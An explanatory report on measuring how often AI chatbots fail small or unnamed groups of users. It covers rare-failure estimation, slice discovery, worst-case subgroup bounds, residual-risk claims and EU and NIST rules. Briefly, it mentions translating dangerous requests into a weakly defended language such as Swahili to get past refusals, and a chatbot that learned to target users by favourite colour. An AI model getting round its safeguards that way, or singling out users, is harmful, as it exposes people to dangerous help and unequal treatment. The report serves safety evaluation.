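The first three results are reasonable. Fifty conversations without a failure don't show that a language's failure rate is zero, and two failures in 50 could easily be chance. The third language keeps most of its measured rate because 1,000 conversations are much stronger evidence than 50.

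In the last row, pooling reduces the estimate from 20% to 3.7%, even though ten failures in 50 conversations would be almost impossible by luck if the true rate were 1%. The method assumes that the languages' true rates come from a common distribution and that, before seeing the results, testers have no reason to expect any particular language to be different. If most languages have similar failure rates and one has a much higher one, that assumption hides the high rate.

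Testers can reduce this risk by pooling each language mainly with similar ones, such as those with about the same amount of training text, or by using a distribution that allows for extreme cases. They should also publish the raw counts, so readers know how much data is behind an estimate before they rely on it. If a language has 50 conversations and no failures, a pooled estimate of 0.9% comes mostly from conversations in other languages.

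### Rare outputs, rare inputs and rare groups

Several recent methods estimate the rates of rare failures with far fewer trials than random sampling needs. Whether they help with a small group of users depends on what is rare.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if someone asked it the same question many times. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful questions once, using its most likely words, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

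The researchers avoid generating 10,000 answers each time by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a case. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It estimates how likely a question is to get a harmful answer, but not which users ask it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a result for one group's phrasing may not hold for another's.

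*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies rare inputs, using maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers. A single value often caused most of the errors. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The paper's method learns which values cause errors, tests those more often, then corrects the estimated error rate to account for the extra tests. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing. But it works only if testers can list every possible value in advance, which they can do for a maths template but not for everything a nurse or an accountant might ask.

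In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure how likely each question in a small test is to produce a bad answer, then use the ten riskiest questions to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to produce one. When they extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. If a test contains no questions from a small group with unusual problems, its ten riskiest questions can't show how the model performs for that group.

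The newest of these methods, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), uses artificial prompts instead of real questions. It generates prompts and searches for those that make a model write far too much or repeat itself. It can estimate the probability of such behaviour with as few as 200 evaluations, and it works on models that outsiders can reach only through an API. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities should not be read as "estimates of deployment prevalence".

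None of the four methods estimates how often a model fails a rare group of users. Kim and colleagues' approach could come closest if testers included the user's language, trade and software among the prompts' interchangeable values, though the result would depend on how realistic those prompts were. Within a known group, importance sampling could also reduce the number of answers testers need for each question, but not the number of people whose questions they have to collect. If a model always fails the same 2% of a group's members, testers still need about 150 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one whom it fails.

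## How can a badly served group be found if nobody has named it?

Testers can collect 3,000 conversations from a group only if someone has thought of that group. To find groups nobody has thought of, they can use software that sorts a model's cases into clusters and looks for those with many failures. They can also calculate the highest failure rate that any group above a certain size could have, without knowing who is in it. Clustering misses many groups, and the calculation covers only groups that the recorded data can describe.

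### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Researchers in medical imaging studied this problem before chatbots were widely used. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes it as "hidden stratification", in which a dataset contains subsets that nobody has recognised and a model may do much worse on some of them.

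One example is a model that detects collapsed lungs and other conditions in chest X-rays. Its overall score for collapsed lungs was 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in X-rays without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers scored the two groups separately, the model got 0.94 on X-rays with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

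The model seems to have relied on the drain to detect a collapsed lung. About 80% of the test cases with a collapsed lung had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model was less reliable for untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

Spotting this pattern took a specialist. Another approach is to list the important subgroups before testing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for hip fractures and found that a model that caught 98.1% of all fractures caught only 90.0% of subtle ones. That gap is based on about four missed fractures out of 38 subtle ones. A list also can't include a group that its author hasn't thought of.

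### Searching for clusters of failures

Automatic slice discovery looks for badly served groups without a list of groups to check. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a well-known method that covers the first three steps below. Testers have to add the fourth step themselves.

1. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers called an embedding. Cases with similar content get similar numbers.
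2. A clustering program groups cases that have similar embeddings and that the tested model handled in a similar way, such as photographs of empty skies in which it wrongly detected a bird.
3. The program describes each cluster that has many errors. Domino's embedding network handles both images and text, so the program can pick the phrase whose embedding is closest to the cluster's.
4. Testers collect new cases that fit the description and measure how often the model fails on them.

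The embedding determines which groups the program can find. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple form of clustering on the X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in a cluster with many errors and 84% of those in a cluster with few, so someone comparing the clusters could well have noticed the pattern. The same technique did not separate out degenerative joint disease in X-rays of bones and joints, although the model scored only 0.76 on it, compared with 0.91 for abnormalities in general. Similarly, if an embedding of chatbot conversations mainly captures topics, it may scatter the speakers of one dialect across dozens of clusters, because they ask about many subjects.

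The program also has to balance content against errors when it forms clusters. If errors get too little weight, the clusters just reflect topics, but if they get too much, the program puts unrelated failures together in a cluster with a very high failure rate.

The retest is necessary because the worst of many clusters will look bad partly by luck, as the worst of CrowdStrike's 120 client descriptions would. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) guards against this by setting the rule for group membership before measuring anything on untouched data.

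The description may also be wrong even if the cluster is real. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people interpret these clusters, found that a description can fit most of the images in a cluster without the model doing badly on all images that fit the description. Different people formed different hypotheses about the same cluster. If a cluster of failed conversations comes mostly from Welsh-speaking farmers, the cause could be the language, the subject or a program that many of them use. Testers can find out which by writing new requests that change one of these at a time.

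### How much does the search find?

To measure how often slice discovery works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings, each with a group they already knew the model handled badly. Some groups were rare in the training data, some broke a pattern that the model relied on, as patients without drains do, and some had unreliable labels. Domino correctly identified 36% of the groups, more than earlier methods did. Because it missed the rest, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no badly served group exists. Even the rare groups made up between 1% and 10% of their category, and a group with 0.01% of a chatbot's traffic would be much harder to isolate.

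Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a version of Domino on real medical images where nobody knew the groups in advance. They sorted the images into 15 clusters, using one set of images to define the clusters and another to measure accuracy. On chest X-rays, the model was about 90% accurate in most clusters but less than 60% accurate in some. Splitting the same patients by recorded features such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low.

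In a set of skin lesion photographs, the researchers found a cluster on which the model was only 5% accurate. The cluster made up about 1% of the test images and contained 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers. The model got about 700 of these images wrong. At most 17 of those errors can be missed cancers, so the rest must be false alarms.

That result may overstate the problem. The clustering program used the model's predictions, so it could group images that the model called cancerous. Since cancer is rare in this dataset, most such predictions would be wrong, and a cluster of them would have low accuracy even if the model had no particular trouble with that kind of lesion. Testing the cluster on new images doesn't remove this effect, because the program also assigns those images to clusters using the model's predictions. Testers would have to define the group by something visible in the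 image, then check whether the model does badly on every image that fits.

The clusters of chest X-rays did not correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity, and the clusters of skin lesions corresponded to visual features such as size and colour. This suggests that the usual demographic breakdowns can miss a model's largest weaknesses. The groups found by slice discovery may also be kinds of image rather than kinds of people, so the method doesn't replace testing whether the model works equally well for women and men.

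Slice discovery also needs data in which the model has already failed. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that a fixed dataset covers some situations much better than others. It proposes actively searching for failures by writing new prompts, a method designed for models that generate images. Mansouri's experiment shows how a fixed dataset can hide failures. He tested models that sort birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and selected a group on which they did well, waterbirds photographed against water. Accuracy was 93.2% when he pasted the same birds onto different water backgrounds, but 40.6% when he pasted them onto land backgrounds. A search of the original pictures in that group would have had few errors to cluster.

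### Slice discovery for language models

According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), most of the early methods dealt with image classification. A chatbot's replies are harder to sort than a choice between two labels. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapt the approach to language model benchmarks. One language model describes the skill each question requires, and a program clusters those descriptions into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones. The program then looks for branches where the tested model scores significantly below a chosen threshold. On a maths benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those involving geometry and trigonometry.

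EvalTree reports a broad skill as a weakness only if the model also does badly on every sufficiently large branch below it. If a model struggles with abstract algebra but handles basic arithmetic well, "algebra" would be a misleading description of the problem. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches they test, so some of the weaknesses could be due to chance and need retesting.

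The method is better suited to finding difficult tasks than badly served users. It instructs the language model to describe the required skill without mentioning the question's specific content, which would probably remove most signs of the user's dialect, job or state of mind. To find groups of users, a tester could instead ask the model what each conversation reveals about the person, but a wrong guess about someone's background would put their conversation in the wrong cluster.

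Human judgement can help when testers have a few examples of a suspicious failure and want to find more. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) test a method in which a program repeatedly picks the online comments it is least certain how to classify, and a person says whether each one belongs to the group. The researchers simulated this with comments that people had already labelled. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately, because such comments share obvious words. Comments that readers had marked as sad or disagreed with were harder to recognise, and simple classifiers often improved little even with nearly 1,000 labels. Because people had already defined all these groups, the experiment did not test whether the program could discover a new one.

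Counting failure clusters is a poor way to learn who is affected, because two models with ten clusters each could expose very different numbers of users to harm. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which searches for failures automatically, found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's average error rate and its number of failure clusters. This may mean, as the paper argues, that models with more errors fail in more diverse ways, but a clustering program can also find more clusters because it has more failures to sort.

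Once testers have confirmed a bad slice, they can keep checking it. *CASPER* (2026) proposes using slices to decide which tests to run first after a change to a system built on a language model. This makes an update less likely to bring back a failure the developer has already fixed.

### How bad could any group's failure rate be?

An evaluator can also put an upper limit on the failure rates of all groups above a certain size, instead of searching for one group. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) first choose some attributes of each case, such as the user's language, age and type of request. They then define the worst-case subpopulation rate as the highest average failure rate in any subpopulation that can be defined by those attributes and makes up at least a fraction α of all cases.

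It can be calculated by giving each case a risk equal to the average failure rate among cases with the same attributes, ranking all cases from highest to lowest risk, and averaging the risks in the top fraction α. No other group of that size or larger can have a higher average, because no case outside the top fraction has a higher risk than any case inside it. If the cut-off falls among cases with the same risk, only some of those cases count.

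In mathematical notation, if q(t) is the risk of the case at position t in the ranking, with t running from 0 for the riskiest to 1 for the safest, the worst-case rate is

W(α) = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(t) dt

Financial analysts use the same calculation, called conditional value at risk, to estimate the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Suppose a chatbot's users fall into three slices. The largest makes up 90% of use and has a failure rate of 0.01%. The second makes up 9% of use and has a failure rate of 0.1%, and the smallest makes up 1% of use and has a failure rate of 5%. The overall failure rate is 0.068%. The table compares the worst-case rates with the simple ceiling from the first section, which is the overall rate divided by the group's share.

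| Group's share of use | Worst-case rate, using the three slices | Simple ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59% | 0.68% |
| 5% | 1.08% | 1.36% |
| 1% | 5% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 68% |

For the worst 5% of use, for example, the calculation takes all of the smallest slice and fills the remaining 4% from the middle slice. The average failure rate is (1 × 5% + 4 × 0.1%) / 5, or 1.08%.

A developer can also start with an acceptable failure rate and find the smallest group that is sure to stay within it. If the acceptable rate is 1%, the equation is

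(0.01 × 5% + (α − 0.01) × 0.1%) / α = 1%

which gives α ≈ 5.4%. Any group that makes up at least 5.4% of use, and that someone could define by combining parts of the three slices, has a failure rate of 1% or less. The simple ceiling protects only groups of 6.8% or more, so knowing the slices improves the guarantee somewhat.

### Estimating the worst-case rate

Testers can measure each failure rate directly when there are three slices, but with dozens of attributes, nearly every case has a unique combination, so testers see only whether it failed, not how likely it was to fail. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the data to predict failures from the attributes. They average its predictions over the fraction α of the remaining cases with the highest predicted risk, then correct this average for the difference between predicted and actual failures among those cases.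 They repeat the procedure with different parts of the data and average the results.

After the correction, the estimate is close to the actual failure rate among the cases that the second model ranked worst. If that model ranks cases badly, those cases won't include some of the riskiest ones, and the estimate will tend to be too low. A low estimate can therefore mean either that no group has a high failure rate or that the second model ranked the cases badly.

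Li and colleagues tried the method on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The average error among the worst-served 5% of patients was up to six times the average for all patients. They also compared four models that identify land use from satellite images, all with about 60% accuracy on pictures from 2003 to 2013. One model had the lowest average loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, but another, based on an image-and-text model called CLIP, had the lowest worst-case loss.

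On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the other three. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33% for the others. The model with the best worst-case score therefore also did best on later images. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four models, and the researchers had included the CLIP-based one because earlier work suggested that it would perform well on new data.

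### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only groups that the chosen attributes can define. Suppose the smallest slice in the example is people who write in Hindi, and a tenth of them type it in Latin letters. If all the failures in the slice happen to those people, their failure rate is 50%. A tester who recorded only the language would still calculate that the worst rate for any group with 0.1% of use is 5%.

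Recording more attributes helps up to a point. If testers add the script, the calculation finds the 50% failure rate. If they keep adding details until they include whether the case failed, every case has a risk of either zero or 100%. The worst group then consists of all the failures plus enough successes to reach the required size, so its failure rate is the simple ceiling, the overall rate divided by α. This limit is valid, but testers could have calculated it without any attributes, and it does not identify who is at risk.

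Like the simple ceiling, Li and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the population that testers sampled, so it wouldn't cover the ChatGPT Enterprise customers whom OpenAI's deployment simulation leaves out.

The estimate becomes less reliable as the group gets smaller. In Li and colleagues' proofs, the upper bound on the estimation error is inversely proportional to the group's share of all cases, so it is ten times as large for the worst 1% of cases as for the worst 10%.

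### When a gap between groups is misleading

The worst 5% of cases may simply be the hardest questions, asked by all kinds of users, rather than cases from a disadvantaged group. A similar problem arises when testers compare named groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that even the best possible predictor will generally do better for some groups than for others, because the groups have different mixes of cases.

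Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of routine medical questions and 10% of complex ones, whoever asks. If 40% of nurses' questions are complex, compared with 10% of other users' questions, the chatbot fails nurses 4.6% of the time and everyone else 1.9% of the time. Nurses see a higher failure rate only because a larger share of their questions are complex.

To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues standardise the failure rates, much as testers do when they compare two models. They reweight the whole population to match the group's mix of cases, then compare the resulting failure rate with the group's own. In the example, both rates are 4.6%, so the difference in complexity explains the whole gap.

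The researchers tried the check on American census data, with models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Other recorded characteristics explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups for income than for insurance. Adjusting for the mix of cases therefore doesn't always make a gap disappear. Their analysis covers predictions with two possible outcomes, so applying it to chatbots extends their argument.

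The check can also make a bad model look acceptable. For example, the chatbot might fail on complex questions because its developer collected too few examples from nurses. After reweighting, the whole gap would still appear to come from complexity, although better training could have reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend publishing the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one.

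Tosh and Hsu compare a model's failure rate for each group with that of the best available model for the same group, rather than comparing groups with one another. If another model failed nurses only 2% of the time on the same questions, 2.6 of the 4.6 percentage points would be avoidable, however difficult the questions are. This comparison needs enough cases from the group to measure both rates, and it can't identify failures as avoidable unless another available model does better. If every available model fails Burmese speakers half the time, none of those failures counts as avoidable.

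Poor labels are harder to deal with than difficult cases. In the X-rays of bones and joints, the original labels marked 92% of fractures as abnormal but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. A model that recognised the disease in the other 40% would get a lower score for it. Label errors can also hide a gap, as when a safety filter misses more harmful replies in Burmese than in English. Pfohl and colleagues warn that testers can't detect such biases from the data alone unless they know how the biases arose. For a chatbot, the most direct remedy is to have people who know the group's language or trade check a random sample of the group's conversations, including those the automatic grader passed.

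Despite these objections, the chatbot in the example still fails the nurses 4.6% of the time, even if their questions explain the whole gap.

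## Which claims about remaining risk can group-by-group results support?

A developer that has measured its model's failure rate in ten languages may be able to claim that the model rarely fails in any of them. However good those results are, they don't support the claim that no group of users faces a high failure rate. Both are residual-risk claims, which describe the risk that remains after testing and safeguards. The table lists four such claims, from weakest to strongest, with invented numbers.

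| Claim | Model sentence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Average | In August, the model failed in fewer than 0.05% of conversations on our website. | A larger random sample from August with a rate clearly above 0.05% |
| Named slices | In each of these ten languages, it failed in fewer than 0.2% of conversations. | A rate clearly above 0.2% in any of the ten |
| Every group above a stated size | It failed in fewer than 2% of conversations for every group that makes up at least 1% of use and that language, age band and type of request can define. | One such group above 2%, such as teenagers asking about health in Spanish |
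| Any group | No group of users faces a high failure rate. | Any group with a high rate, however small and whatever its members share |

A claim about the average failure rate needs a random sample from the population it names, a grading rule, a definition of what counts as one case, and a margin of error. If the grader is reliable, testing can establish the claim for the month the sample comes from. Extending it to the next month assumes that neither the users nor the model will change much. The claim still holds if the developer later discovers 20 people whom the model fails every time, because it is only about the average.

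To draw conclusions beyond a fixed set of prompts, developers must also assume that those prompts represent the wider set. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they resemble. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark may happen to contain easy questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set.

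Testing can also establish that none of the ten named slices has a failure rate above 0.2%. To do this, testers need enough conversations from each slice, margins strict enough for all ten limits to hold at once, and a grader that works in all ten languages. The claim also limits the average failure rate to 0.2%, but only if the slices cover everyone.

To support the claim about every group above a stated size, testers must record the chosen attributes for each conversation and estimate the worst-case subpopulation failure rate. Testing can also establish this claim, unless there are so many attributes or the groups are so small that the estimate becomes unreliable. The simple ceiling supports a weaker version of the claim without any attributes. If the average failure rate is below 0.05%, every group with at least 1% of conversations has a failure rate below 5%.

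The claim that no group of users has a high failure rate can't be tested until "group" and "high" are defined. If any set of people counts as a group, a single failure makes the claim false, because the people the model failed are a group. A sensible definition covers only people who share some feature that existed before the conversation, and it sets a number for "high". Even with these definitions, testing alone can't establish the claim.

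### Why a clean sample can't clear every group

Suppose one model never fails, and a second gives the same replies except that it always fails one group, whose conversations make up one in 100 million. If testers draw a million conversations at random, there is a 99% chance that none comes from that group, in which case the two models produce identical results.

Any rule for turning test results into a verdict can give the two models different verdicts at most 1% of the time. A rule that clears the safe model 95% of the time must therefore clear the unsafe one at least 94% of the time.

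The same argument works for any sample size. If a group accounts for a share w of conversations, the chance that a sample of n conversations includes anyone from the group is at most n × w, so a small enough group will almost certainly be missed. A bigger sample only reduces the size of the group that can go undetected. For a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, a group that makes up one in 100 million users has 12 people.

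Stratified sampling doesn't solve this, because testers can oversample only groups they can identify. Grading every conversation instead of a sample would solve it if the grader never made mistakes, but the results would show only what happened to past users.

A developer has to add an assumption to extend a claim from a sample to all groups. The simplest is that groups below a stated size don't matter for the purpose at hand, which limits the claim to every group above that size.

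A developer could instead assume that similar requests have similar failure rates, so that testing one conversation also provides evidence about similar ones. This assumption is often reasonable, but it failed when Angell and colleagues reworded harmful questions and when a chatbot learned to target users by their favourite colour.

Restricting what users can enter leaves fewer cases to test. If a model sees only the answers to three multiple-choice questions with four options each, there are 64 possible inputs, and testers can try all of them many times. This shows how the model's replies vary but not how a reply affects the person who reads it, since the same diet tips can help one user and endanger another.

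For some failures, restricting what the model can do is more dependable than testing it group by group. A booking assistant without permission to delete records can't delete anyone's, whichever group they belong to. The evidence is the software's permissions, not a sample of conversations, and it covers only failures that require the missing permission.

### Rewriting an overclaim

Suppose a company tests its chatbot on 20,000 conversations from August in each of ten languages, each from a different user. It sets an upper bound on the failure rate for each language so that there is a 95% chance that all ten bounds hold at once.

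| Language | Share of all conversations | Failures in 20,000 | Measured rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 2 | 0.010% | 0.046% |
| Spanish | 14% | 2 | 0.010% | 0.046% |
| Portuguese | 8% | 3 | 0.015% | 0.055% |
| Hindi | 6% | 6 | 0.030% | 0.078% |
| French | 5% | 2 | 0.010% | 0.046% |
| German | 4% | 1 | 0.005% | 0.037% |
| Japanese | 4% | 3 | 0.015% | 0.055% |
| Arabic | 3% | 8 | 0.040% | 0.093% |
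| Indonesian | 1% | 5 | 0.025% | 0.071% |
| Swahili | 1% | 24 | 0.120% | 0.199% |
| All others | 4% | not tested | unknown | 100% |

The company's summary reads: "Our model fails in only 0.014% of conversations, so everyone can use it safely in any language."

The figure of 0.014% is the average for the ten tested languages, weighted by use, but the summary presents it as the rate for all conversations. It is also an estimate, and the true rate could be several times as high. "Everyone" turns an average into a claim about any group, and "any language" includes the 4% of conversations that nobody tested. The company could defend these sentences instead:

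- In the ten languages we tested, which made up 96% of conversations in August, the model failed in an estimated 0.014% of conversations. The true rate was probably below 0.053%.
- The failure rate was below 0.2% in each of the ten languages. It was highest in Swahili, where we measured 0.12%, compared with 0.01% in English.
- Any group that made up at least a tenth of conversations in these languages had a failure rate below 0.53%.
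- We did not test other languages, which made up 4% of conversations. They could add up to 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate.
- We did not measure failure rates by age, occupation or software.

The 0.053% is the average of the ten upper bounds, weighted by use, and dividing it by a tenth gives 0.53%. All the limits follow from the same ten bounds, so there is a 95% chance that they are all correct, provided the grader is reliable in every language.

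The untested languages make up 4% of conversations, so they can add at most 4 percentage points to the overall failure rate, even if every conversation in them fails. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01% to just over 4%. Almost all of that range comes from the untested languages, even though the company has graded 200,000 other conversations.

The untested languages would add at most 0.008 points if the model did no worse in them than in Swahili. It may do worse, because companies tend to test their biggest languages first, so the rest may include some with even less training data than Swahili.

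A better option is to draw 3,000 conversations at random from the untested languages. If none fails, the company can be 95% confident that these languages add less than 0.004 points to the overall failure rate, a thousandth of the previous limit. It still couldn't promise much to speakers of any one of them, because a language that accounts for a hundredth of the untested conversations could have a failure rate of up to 10%.

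### Which claim does a real system card make?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. An average can support one step, but it isn't enough on its own for any step that extends a conclusion from the people in the sample to other people.

OpenAI's results for the Codex coding agent in its GPT-6 Astra system card could be part of a safety case, though the card isn't a full one. OpenAI found 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed employee tasks, or 0.063%. If the tasks were independent, the 95% upper bound on the average rate would be about 0.084%. But an average can hide a much higher rate in a small group of tasks. If all 34 flags came from one kind of task that made up 1% of the sample, the rate for that kind would be about 6%.

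OpenAI doesn't apply this average to outside customers. A safety case for those customers would need either evidence that their tasks resemble those of OpenAI's employees or a safeguard that works for any task, such as software that blocks deletions until a person approves them.

Williams and colleagues forecast that no new type of misbehaviour would exceed 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. This is also a claim about an average, made separately for each type of failure. Anthropic's harmless rate of 96.34% for Claude Opus 5 is likewise an average, taken over test requests in seven languages. Anthropic could support a claim about each language without running more tests by publishing the seven rates, with sample sizes, beside that figure.

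### Should the average decide which model to use?

If all failures are equally severe, the total expected harm is the average failure rate multiplied by the number of conversations. This is a serious argument for choosing the model with the lower average failure rate, even when its failures are concentrated in small groups of users.

Suppose two models would each handle 10 million conversations. Model P fails 0.01% of the time for everyone, which makes 1,000 failures. Model Q fails only 500 times, but 400 of those failures happen to a group of 400 people who have one conversation each, so everyone in that group is certain to experience one. Choosing P to spread the risk more evenly would spare those 400 people but cause about 900 more failures among everyone else. Someone who didn't know which group they were in would prefer Q because it halves their chance of a failure.

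The case against Q is that real people often know which group they belong to. A Swahili speaker isn't reassured to hear that she might have been born speaking English. Under P, each user accepts a risk of one in 10,000 in return for a product that nearly always works, but under Q the 400 people get nothing in return, because the product never works for them. And if one product after another works badly for the same small languages and unusual trades, the same people are harmed every time.

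Treating all failures as equally severe is also a strong assumption. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that safety engineers may prefer a system that fails often but harmlessly to one that fails rarely but catastrophically. Yu and colleagues account for severity by converting benchmark failures into expected financial losses, which they roughly estimate to be on the order of $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. That total may be enough for a finance department, but it doesn't show how the losses are distributed across groups of users.

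If the developer knows who the 400 people are, it can send their conversations to P and everyone else's to Q. That leaves about 100 failures, instead of the 500 or 1,000 it would get from using only one of them. If it can't split the conversations this way, it can at least warn the 400. So even someone who cares only about the total number of failures has a reason to want failure rates for each group.

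The same reasoning applies to tasks. The Princeton researchers note that developers can fix or work around failures that always occur on the same tasks, but not failures that strike different tasks on each run. Averages don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. A group of models scored about 83% on average on two sets of reasoning questions that NIST examined. In the set that involved reading simple tables, results depended more on the question and varied less across repeated attempts at the same question than in the set that involved judging logical arguments.

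A compromise is to choose the model with the lowest average failure rate among those that stay below a limit, such as 1%, in every known slice. If conversations can't be redirected, this rule picks P over Q and accepts the 900 extra failures. That seems wrong if a failure means a badly formatted table. The choice is easier to defend if the failures are dangerous medical answers and nobody can warn the 400 people, though others would say that 900 dangerous answers are worse than 400, whoever receives them. Arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, but publishing only the overall rate hides it.

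### Objections to reporting by group

The company in the invented example could state what it left out at no cost. Grading the extra sample of 3,000 conversations would add only 1.5% to the 200,000 it has already graded, and would remove most of the uncertainty about the total. Beyond these two steps, cost is a fair consideration, because testing many groups is expensive. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" partly through the principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, which weighs the benefit of each further reduction against its cost. By that standard, a developer has a much stronger duty to test replies to suicidal users than to measure formatting errors in every dialect.

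Privacy is a harder problem, because measuring a group's failure rate may require a developer to know who belongs to it. Some groups can be measured without this information. For example, a company can hire Swahili speakers to write and grade test conversations, and it only needs to count real Swahili conversations to know their share of use. Data on health, religion and ethnic origin is more sensitive. European law lets developers process such data to detect bias, but *Article 4a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added to the EU AI Act in 2026, sets strict conditions. Developers may use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also restrict access to it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

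The original Act had a narrower rule, Article 10(5), which van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) discusses. The new article extends the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and models, but doesn't require anyone to use it. The ban on sharing the data could make it harder for outside auditors to check a developer's results by group. Publishing only counts, and leaving out groups of only a few people, would reduce the risk of exposing individuals.

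Another objection is that groups can always be split further. Among Hindi users, those who type in Latin letters may fare much worse than the rest, and testers could divide them again by region, age and phone. Testers can defend where they stop if they choose a list of attributes and a minimum group size before testing. They can split further where they have a reason, such as a grader that struggles with one script, and report what they haven't examined. Many safety benchmarks don't report even which kinds of risk they leave out. Only 72 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed do.

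Publishing weak spots can also help attackers. If a company announces that its model refuses fewer dangerous requests in Swahili, people who want help with a crime can translate their requests into Swahili. The company should therefore fix such a weakness before publishing it, or at first give the details only to regulators and auditors. It should still disclose that the model gives wrong medical answers in Swahili, because this is of little use to an attacker and Swahili speakers need to know it. Determined attackers can also find a weak language by trying several, which ordinary users have no reason to do.

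A developer might respond to a high failure rate in one language by withdrawing support for that language, which would lower the system's overall failure rate. If the developer published each group's share of use beside its failure rate, readers could at least see the withdrawal.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act contains the most specific legal requirements, but they don't apply yet. They cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July moved the main deadline from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 as the deadline for AI built into regulated products.

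The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers to reduce risk until both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are acceptable. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. The article gives no number and doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. It divides risk by hazard rather than by user. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate", other vulnerable groups, but the article doesn't require a failure rate for each group.

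The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written during negotiations over the law, called this unworkable and argued for weighing costs against benefits. The final wording still applies the requirement to each hazard, but only for "relevant" risks that providers can reasonably reduce.

Two other provisions come closer to supporting claims about named groups. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Annex IV*, as worded before the July amendments, calls for technical documentation that gives accuracy for specific groups as well as overall. Both provisions cover only the groups for whom the provider intends the system, so a provider that did not intend its system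 for Swahili speakers might argue that it need not report their accuracy. The instructions also go to the organisation that uses the system, which may not pass them on to the people the system affects.

A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk under the Act. Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers decide in advance what level of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, is acceptable. A failure that affected only a few thousand speakers of one language might not qualify as systemic.

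American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary best practices for people who evaluate AI. According to the Princeton comment, it advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing results for individual test questions as well as averages. Readers could then group the questions by language or topic and calculate the failure rate for each group, but results for test questions can't show which users a model fails.

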